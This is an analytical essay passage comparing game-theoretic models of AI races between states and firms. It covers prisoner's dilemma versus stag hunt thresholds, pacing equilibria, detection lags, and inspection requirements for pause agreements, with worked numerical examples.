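Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, get the same two games from different payoffs. Two countries each develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*,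 which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise a stag hunt. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the switch comes at a cost of 24. There is no solo threshold here either, since one accelerating country already brings the whole cost.

The two models differ in what happens when both sides hold back. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses to a rival. In the RAND model, somebody still gets AGI, only more slowly, and a country that accelerates alone is less likely to come second. The harm from coming second therefore raises the matching threshold in the RAND model but has no effect on it in the essay.

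Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a one-shot game, that can be true only above the matching threshold, because below it each state would gain by racing while the other held back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts below the threshold, with a one-shot dilemma in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other. When Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, conditions for cooperation could appear. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, claims more cautiously that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, a claim that requires no estimate of *p*.

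A race can also become a stag hunt if the value of cooperation rises. Babic and Wong (2026), writing in *Fortune*, say that part of the "stag" for the United States and China is preventing mistakes together, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other. If preventing such mistakes were worth 5 to each state in the first table above, the matching threshold would fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

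### Whether a reason to race is a reason to stop

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that give a state a reason to race also put it above the matching threshold. They are responding to a proposal that the United States build superintelligence through a national project before China does. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

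One risk of building an AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces is war. A rival has reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds, unless it doesn't know about the project, doesn't understand the stakes or thinks it can win the race itself. Another risk is loss of control, since such a system could destroy its owner as well. Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end the democracy that the project set out to defend.

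This is a better argument that a disaster would be severe than that one is likely. An AI powerful enough to defeat an army could do a state great harm if control failed, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that failure is. They give one reason to worry about it, though. Only a very fast rise in capability would produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with a slow one, and in theory the risk of losing control is also highest when capability rises fast.

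They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and that even very imperfect inspection could make cooperation possible. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

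In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with survival would go ahead. To prefer stopping, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build. If the risks of war and domestic takeover raised the danger of building from 10 to 60 per cent, 40 per cent confidence would be enough. How reliable inspection must be therefore depends on probabilities that the paper leaves open.

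### When one side is ahead

The two states in the first table are identical. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put one state ahead and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. As in the RAND model, one state still wins after a pause. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*.

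The rule for who wins is the one that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with a decisiveness of 1/σ. (Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ really measures luck.) If a state would win with probability *P* when both sides do the same thing, its thresholds for the cost of disaster are

matching: *C* = *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − *P*)/0.15 − 1

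solo: *C* = 0.85*W*(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*)/0.15 − 1.

For equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these come to 1.6 and 8.9. If losing is less bad (*W* = 0.7), they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2 at *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2.

A lead pulls the two sides' thresholds apart. The next table applies the formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
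|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Both race | Both race or both stop | Both race or both stop | Both stop |
| 73% | Both race | Both race | Both stop | Both stop |
| 88% | Both race | Leader stops, laggard races | Both stop | Both stop |

Roussel and colleagues use the name "Subversion" for the case in which only the laggard races. With the 88 per cent lead, the leader would still win 62 per cent of the time if it stopped racing, so it can be careful. The laggard has little chance unless it races.

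They also describe racing as most dominant when the rivals are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, since both powers would then get the technology at about the same time and keep the present balance. The formulas partly support both views. When *C* is 2, rivals can sustain a truce if they are level but not if there is a 73 per cent leader. When *C* is 5, level rivals might still race out of mistrust, but a clear lead makes stopping the only equilibrium.

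The 15 per cent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction in these surveys are often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but we can't infer from them whether any government thinks a disaster is one, five or ten times as bad as winning is good.

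### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to contradict all this, since in its model the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy. Deploying an AGI of value *V* costs the leader *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each player *D*. In the version where the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

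leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/π, but a player who leads expects to profit only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 8, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100, a player will deploy at any value above 10 but can expect to profit only above 35. The range from 10 to 35 is the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 200 raises the top of the range to 60 and leaves the bottom at 10.

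Tan compares two ways of responding to a race that someone will finish, which corresponds to the column of the first table above in which the rival races. He notes that Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while his own players take the rival's acceleration as given. Both results can hold in the same stag hunt, depending on what the states expect of each other.

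The disaster term also drops out only because a follower adds no danger. In the first table a second racer adds danger, so if the disaster is bad enough, stopping is worthwhile even when the other player races. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, so that the chance of a safe AGI after τ years is 1 − e^(−λτ). With λ = 0.2, waiting ten years instead of five would raise that chance from 63 to 86 per cent. Two players who both waited could share this benefit, but the comparison between leader and follower omits it because it fixes the date of deployment.

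### The case for a real dilemma

Someone who thinks disaster unlikely can accept most of these models and still conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 5 per cent risk of disaster makes the race a stag hunt only if disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. It may well be that bad for a government that puts its citizens' survival above everything else. But one reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, for instance to a leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing. In that case, the risk above which the race becomes a stag hunt would rise towards 50 per cent, where Ash put it.

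Opponents of a pause also have a point about the cost of losing. In the first table, with *p* at 22 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, and a state should stop if it is at least 48 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is as bad as a disaster, so that the loser gets −40 instead of −10, the game is still a stag hunt and the matching threshold stays at 20 per cent. But the solo threshold disappears, and the confidence required rises to 94 per cent. A government that can't be that sure will race, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued along these lines in September, when he said that the United States could neither trust China nor verify what it did. If holding back only slows the race, as in the RAND model, a high enough cost of losing produces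 a true prisoner's dilemma.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, thinks that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good, so either side could break out of an agreement before the other had time to react.

Stopping might also do less for safety than these tables assume. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before arguing against it. One premise of that case is that progress in making AI safe depends on research with the most advanced models. If so, a pause mostly postpones the danger, and a payoff of 0 for stopping together is too high.

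### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the risk, and they list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that the states in the first table hold different estimates of *p*, that each applies its own estimate to both programmes, and that each knows the other's estimate.

| | B's estimate is 10% | B's estimate is 22% | B's estimate is 30% |
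|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate is 10% | Both race | Both race | A races, B stops |
| A's estimate is 22% | Both race | Both race or both stop | Both stop |
| A's estimate is 30% | A stops, B races | Both stop | Both stop |

A state that puts the risk at 10 per cent races whoever it faces, so the more optimistic side can prevent a mutual stop by itself. If both estimates are honest guesses scattered around the true risk, the lower one will usually be too low, and some races will happen that neither state would have wanted had it known the true risk. New evidence of danger also matters more when it persuades the more optimistic state. If A's estimate is 10 per cent and B's is 22, convincing B that the risk is 30 per cent only makes B drop out while A carries on, whereas convincing A that it is 22 per cent makes a mutual stop possible.

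If their estimates are private, two states may race even if both put the risk at 22 per cent. Each must judge whether the other is worried enough to stop, and whether the other believes the same of it. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This uncertainty is separate from hidden capability and hidden conduct. An inspector could report exactly how good a country's models are and whether its data centres are running without knowing how dangerous its leaders think the technology is.

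The two sides may also disagree about whose AI is safer. Tan finds that a player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, worth *D*(π_self − π_rival), which he calls the saviour premium. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, is 100, and a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The premium is then 10, more than the deployment cost of 8, so the player would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. Here a worse catastrophe makes the player hurry, because it raises the premium. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at most one can be right about whose AI is safer. Tan sees the same logic in the public reasons that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have given for staying in the race.

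## Repeated races in which rivals see each other's moves

Rivals who can watch each other and change speed at any time can each hold back on the condition that the other does too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace. They find that at intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms might either keep to a safe pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

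### Two cutoffs

The firms have the speeds, profits and safety threshold described in the first section. Fudenberg and Koh focus on plans in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, not on how they got there. Economists call an equilibrium in such plans a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The theorem is about two pairs of plans. In the racing pair, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pair, while the firms are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then advance along with it. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

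Suppose α = 2, β = 1, the discount rate *r* is 3 and safety advances at a speed *g* of 0.5. The hazard is 0.9 whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year and the hazard is 9 per cent a year.

Start both firms level on the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no risk. Per unit of initial profit, this is worth

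1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400.

If both race, profit grows at α − β = 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would:

1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

Both firms therefore prefer mutual pacing, because slowing down together gives up 0.5 of growth but removes a hazard of 0.9. In general, mutual pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here.

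A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress keeps cutting into its profit. A firm that is ahead and on the threshold loses (1 − *g*)α = 1.0 of growth by slowing to the speed of safety. That is more than the 0.9 of hazard it avoids, so against a rival that always races, it does better to race too. These two comparisons give the theorem's cutoffs.

| Hazard | In the example | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
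|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria, even though pacing is worth 16 per cent more to each firm. The theorem does not rule out other kinds of equilibria. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same.

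Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. With the hazard at 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if *g* is below 0.1, and pacing is the only one if *g* is above 0.55. In this model, safety research therefore both reduces the danger at a given speed and makes firms more willing to slow down. The second effect is this strong because the danger jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard rises from zero in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to full speed.

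Stronger rivalry (a higher β) also makes pacing easier to sustain. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because each firm's progress would cancel most of what its rival gained by racing. The upper cutoff would stay at 1.0, so the racing equilibrium would be no easier to escape.

### Slowing down alone

When firms are equally capable, one that slows down while its rival races bears the same risk and earns less, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm, which is now the rival.

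A leader can gain some safety by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or about a year of full-speed work on the ten-year scale. It paces for two years while its rival races to catch up. Racing from the start would be worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's initial profit. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival paces too once it has caught up, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again.

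The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects to happen when the rival catches up. A rival that plans to race whatever happens will still race after watching the leader hold back for two years. While it is behind, the rival races in both cases, because slowing down would make the leader wait longer for it to catch up, and so make the leader less willing to wait at all.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader will not wait for a rival that is too far behind. In the example, it waits on the threshold only if its lead is below about 0.29, or nearly three years of full-speed work. A lead of that size makes its profit 2.4 times its rival's. In some of the one-shot models in the previous section, a clear lead instead made a truce easier, because the leader could slow down and still probably win. In this model, a leader that waits gives up the lead that makes it more profitable.

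Firms can also wait too long to start pacing. If they are level but above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard during the pause. With these numbers, they pause only if they are less than 0.062 above the threshold, a gap they reach after about 15 months of racing. Beyond that, both firms race forever under the pacing plans.

Firms in this model can resume racing after a pause, which limits what a firm can achieve by slowing down first. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that no equilibrium has both firms racing forever if each sees the other's moves perfectly and both are known to be rational. Once one firm stops, its rival can choose what to do knowing that the firm won't restart.

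### The threat of racing

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race permanently after any breach, a strategy called grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms start level on the threshold, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing.

This condition is simpler than the one for the repeated dilemma, where a cheat gained for a round before the punishment began. In continuous time with no detection lag, the rival sees a firm speed up and answers at once. The cheat gets no head start, only the mutual race, so it swaps 0.400 for 0.345. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not even appear in the cutoffs. (Hiding new capability until deployment brings the temptation back.)

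The threat must also be credible, which it is if the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, because each firm then wants to race if the other will. At higher hazards, a leader would rather slow down for a while than carry out the punishment. Pacing survives even then, because the theorem's pacing plans do not depend on endless punishment. If one firm breaks away, its rival races to catch up and the two can then go back to pacing, whereas under grim trigger a single mistake would start a permanent race.

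Below the lower cutoff, no punishment can sustain permanent pacing, because each firm can always guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing. The best deal for the firms is also not always safe. In the middle range, if they are patient enough that *r* plus the hazard is below α, both can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This result does not apply in the example, where *r* plus the hazard is 3.9 and α is 2. Where it does apply, the two firms could cooperate with each other while exposing everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

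Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if *g* is above one half and *r* is above α. Their reasoning starts with a firm that pauses. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival's interest in avoiding one protects both firms.

### A race with a finishing line

Neither firm in this model can win. The leader earns more than its rival, but both stay in business until a disaster occurs. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a race with a finishing line, and finds that the distance to that line matters a great deal.

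Two teams each need *W* steps to reach a dominant AI. A safe team takes one step a round, while a team that ignores safety takes *s* steps, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds. In each round the teams share an income *b* in proportion to their speeds, and a safe team pays a cost *c*. The first team to finish takes a prize *B*, which the teams split if they finish together. A team that always ignores safety loses all its earnings to a setback with probability *p*.

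Some teams are always safe, others are always unsafe, and conditional teams start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Teams belong to a population of 100 and are more likely to copy strategies that earn more, rather than calculating their best strategy. The model therefore predicts which behaviour spreads.

In the main example, *s* is 1.5, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *B* is 10,000. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth about 100 a step, so the income of 4 hardly matters. Ignoring it, and measuring payoffs per round as a share of *B*/*W*, a team gets:

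| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33. But safety spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. The 3 comes from adding the two entries in the bottom row, where an unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. Between 0.33 and 0.78, teams come to develop unsafely, although all would do better if all were safe.

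This range contains both games from the previous section. When *p* is 0.6, a team gets 0.6 by being unsafe against a safe rival and 0.5 by being safe too, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is 0.7, the payoff for being unsafe against a safe rival falls to 0.45 and the game is a stag hunt, but imitation still leads to the worse equilibrium.

Being able to respond does not help in the short race. A conditional team falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round. It then copies the rival and goes just as fast, but it never makes up the half-step, so the rival wins the whole prize. The threshold for conditional teams is therefore the same 0.78. With five teams it rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

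In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so income decides the outcome. An unsafe team gains little from being half a step ahead, and a conditional rival removes its income advantage from the second round on. If nobody outside the race detects unsafe work, always-safe teams prevail only when *p* is above 0.64, but Han and colleagues find that conditional teams prevail when *p* is above 0.25.

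Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones only when *p* is above 0.5. Han and colleagues therefore argue that teams are too cautious between the two thresholds, and that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in some long races. That advice does not easily apply to catastrophic risk, because they measure welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

The lower threshold also depends on a questionable formula. A conditional team that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in almost every round, so under the model's own rule it should run almost the full risk of a setback, but the payoff formula gives it no risk. Once that risk is included, conditional teams prevail when *p* is above 0.5, which is exactly when safety is better for the teams as a group. Han and colleagues get the same 0.5 in a variant where one team's setback also wipes out its rival's earnings.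 This matches the grim-trigger result of Fudenberg and Koh. When rivals can see and answer each other quickly, and no small lead is decisive, they can sustain restraint whenever it benefits them jointly.

Outside scrutiny also has more effect in a long race than in a short one. Suppose an unsafe team has a 50% chance of being found out in each round, and loses that round's income if it is. In the long race, safety then prevails even if *p* is zero. In the short race, the same scrutiny makes almost no difference, because losing an income of 4 matters little when the prize is 10,000.

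Imitation is a reasonable assumption when many teams run many races and can learn from the results. It is less convincing for the few companies closest to AGI, which may run only one race.

### When victory ends the game

Many people who doubt that AI rivals can cooperate argue that there will be no later rounds in which to punish a cheat. An article from the Lowy Institute, for example, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not hold for the United States and China because whichever country reaches AGI first would keep its advantage almost indefinitely, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first.

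Either a decisive win or a disaster can end the game in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A greater chance of a decisive win favours racing because it rewards only one firm, whereas a greater chance of disaster favours pacing because both firms would lose their profits.

Cooperation is possible, though, even in a game that is certain to end. If a game has a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, it will end eventually, but in any given round the players still expect to meet again. In the repeated dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, labs that discount future payoffs by 5 per cent a round for time alone can sustain pacing as long as the chance of the game ending after each round is below 47 per cent.

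That calculation leaves out the prize. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *q* that one lab wins outright and gets *V*, while the other gets nothing more. Labs at the same speed are equally likely to win, but a lab racing alone wins with probability 0.8. In the round in which it cheats, a lab now gains 2 in income plus 0.3*qV* from its better chance at the prize. It loses 2 in every later round, if there is one. Pacing holds when

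2 + 0.3*qV* ≤ 2*d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* = 0.95(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the race ends each round | Average length in rounds | Largest prize at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1,101 |
| 10% | 10 | 326 |
| 20% | 5 | 72 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 |

A lab earns 3 in each round of mutual pacing. If the race lasts 20 rounds on average, labs can sustain pacing even when winning is worth 367 times that amount, but if it lasts only two or three, they cannot do so even when winning is worth twice that amount. When winning is worth 10,000, labs can sustain pacing only if the chance of the race ending in each round is just under 1 per cent or lower.

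Racing might also end the contest sooner. If the contest has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a given round when both labs pace and a 20 per cent chance when either races, the largest prize at which pacing holds falls from 1,101 to 103. A lab that starts racing then has a better chance at the prize and gets that chance sooner. In the extreme case where a lab that races alone is certain to win immediately, its rival has no opportunity to punish it.

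These numbers leave out the risk of disaster, which Abraham and colleagues include when they turn their RAND model into a repeated game. In each round, AGI arrives with probability *q*, and the countries then get the one-shot payoffs. Until then, they get interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. In the earlier one-shot example (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.2), mutual restraint required a shared cost of acceleration, *c*, above 24. With interim returns of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formulas give the following costs.

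| Chance that AGI arrives each round | Cost needed if countries use grim trigger | Cost needed if policies are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 42 |
| 25% | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 12 | 26 |
| 100% | 24 | 24 |

In the last column, each country chooses one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Repetition then makes cooperation harder, because a country that accelerates alone collects the higher interim return every round and its rival never responds. With grim trigger, countries do respond to each other, so a longer race makes cooperation easier. If AGI has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, they can hold back even if there is no risk of disaster.

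In a later RAND paper, Root starts with the one-shot dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage and adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough. Root finds that each addition, including repeated play, strengthens the incentive to compete. The paper's summary does not identify the assumption behind the result for repetition. That result is compatible with the folk theorem, which does not guarantee cooperation.

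Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but note that it might rise as research accumulates. A rising chance would strengthen the objection. If both labs know that after a certain date a win will be so close that neither can be deterred from racing, cooperation unravels from that date back to the present, just as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this if labs still see a good enough chance of many more rounds. But confident forecasts that AGI is a year or two away could weaken restraint now.

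This unravelling happens only in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs, including both the prize and the risk of disaster, make the game a stag hunt, mutual pacing is an equilibrium even in the last round, when there is no future punishment to support it.

The objection also assumes that the first side to break an agreement is likely to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the violator's chance of winning as a separate quantity. In its model, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the other side detects a violation quickly, the violator might have only about a 50 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. Suppose that race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that losing is also worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 2.5 times as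 much as continued cooperation. If slow detection raised the violator's chance of winning to 90 per cent, victory would need to be worth only about 1.4 times as much.

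## Repeated races in which a rival's moves are hidden or seen late

Slow detection helps a cheat even in a contest that nobody can win outright, because the cheat profits for longer before its rival responds. The repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much delay restraint can survive. Suppose both labs play grim trigger, but each learns what the other did only in time to respond *k* rounds later. (They must also be slow to learn their own payoffs, which would give the cheat away.) A lab that starts racing gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

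(5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Pacing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), so neither lab gains by cheating when

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of six rounds (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48). With a discount factor of 0.95, it survives a lag of up to 13 rounds. A 10 per cent chance that the race ends after each round would reduce the effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.855, and pacing would then survive a lag of at most four rounds.

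A fixed lag is worse for restraint than an unpredictable one of the same average length. If the rival has a constant chance of discovering the cheating after each round, pacing holds when that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 11 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9. Discovery then takes nine rounds on average, yet pacing holds, whereas it fails with a fixed lag of seven. Cheating might go undetected for twenty rounds, but discounting gives rounds that far off much less weight than the risk of discovery after one or two.

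Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove a more general result. If news of every move arrives within *K* rounds, the players can treat the game as *K* + 1 separate games, which they call threads. With *K* = 2, the three threads start with rounds 1, 4, 7, rounds 2, 5, 8, and rounds 3, 6, 9. Before each round of a thread, every player knows what happened in that thread's previous round. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without a lag, except that its discount factor is δ³ instead of δ. So for any lag with a fixed limit, players can sustain whatever patient players can sustain with instant news, if they are even more patient. Under further conditions, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers extend this result to lags with no limit and to news that occasionally never arrives.

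The theorem applies when the players face the same game in every round. In an AI race the game changes, because a lab that cheats for six rounds has a better model in the seventh. The lab may keep that lead even after its rival discovers the cheating, whereas in the simple dilemma discovery ends the advantage and both labs get 1 from then on.

### When rivals see only released models

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to the pacing model from the previous section. A firm deploys each AI model a fixed time *L* after building it, and its rival learns of the model only then. Profits and the risk of disaster depend only on deployed models. Both firms play grim trigger.

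The lag helps a firm that secretly starts racing in two ways. Its rival notices nothing until the first of the faster models comes out. The rival then starts racing at once, but its own faster models take another *L* to reach the market. During that time, the cheat's deployed models improve at full speed while the rival's improve only at the safe speed, *g*. This gives the cheat a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close because both firms now improve at full speed.

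The numbers from the previous section show how long a lag pacing can survive. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit. Counting from the release of its first faster model, the cheat's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 while the rival's models are still improving slowly. Discounting and the hazard together take away 3.9, so the net rate of decline is 2.4. Once both firms' faster models are out, profit grows at only 1 and the net rate is 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

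(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

With no lag, this is 1/2.9 = 0.345, the value of mutual racing. It rises with *L* and reaches 0.400 when e^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, so the critical lag is 0.61. If one unit of time is ten years, as before, pacing holds as long as firms reveal their models within about six years of building them.

That seems very lenient, but the critical lag depends heavily on the hazard. The same calculation at other hazards gives:

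| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing holds at any lag |

Impatience also shortens the lag that firms can tolerate. At a hazard of 9 per cent, firms that discounted the future at 60 per cent a year instead of 30 could tolerate a lag of only 2.9 years. A delay of several months between building a model and releasing it would therefore determine the outcome only near the bottom of the range, where firms are barely willing to pace even with no lag.

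The two ends of the table correspond to one-shot games. If the lag were infinite, no firm could respond to another, so each would in effect choose once between pacing and racing. That choice would be a prisoner's dilemma at hazards between 5 and 10 per cent and a stag hunt above 10 per cent. In the stag hunt, pacing needs no threat to support it, so seeing the rival's moves would add nothing. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag and hazard, because a firm that starts level gains nothing by slowing alone.

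The model probably understates what a firm can gain from secrecy, because it assumes that an unreleased AI system earns the firm nothing. A real lab can use such a system to speed up its own research. The model also treats unreleased systems as harmless, although a lab could lose control of one before anyone outside knew it existed.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), could reveal it. In the model, this shortens *L* without changing when a firm releases anything.

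### A deadline that gets shorter

Detection that is fast enough when an agreement begins may be too slow two years later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies an agreement between two countries to pause AI development when one is six months behind. The follower could secretly resume development and overtake the leader's frozen models before the leader finds out and restarts.

At the start of the pause, catching up in secret would take the follower 12 months, twice its original lag. In the model, about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later goes faster. After one year of compliance the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7.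 An agreement that ensures cheating is detected within ten months would therefore be enough at first, but a year later the follower could catch up before being detected, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered, and 1 if its rival catches it in time and restarts the race. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so it does not pay when

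*q* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 0.32.

This fraction has the same form as the one in the repeated dilemma. In both, the numerator is what a cheat gains if nobody responds, and the denominator is how much a response reduces the cheat's payoff. In the dilemma, players must be patient enough to make up for the delay before a response, whereas here the odds of discovery must be high enough.

At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret programme within 12 months. If discoveries come at random, they can take 31 months on average to find one. After two years, that average must fall to 15 months. Faster inspection costs more, and the extra expense can end an agreement that both sides would otherwise keep.

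However, deterring a country that weighs its payoffs is easier than protecting against one that cheats anyway. At the 32 per cent threshold, a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10 per cent, inspectors would need to find a programme within an average of 5.2 months at the start of the pause, and 2.5 months two years into it.

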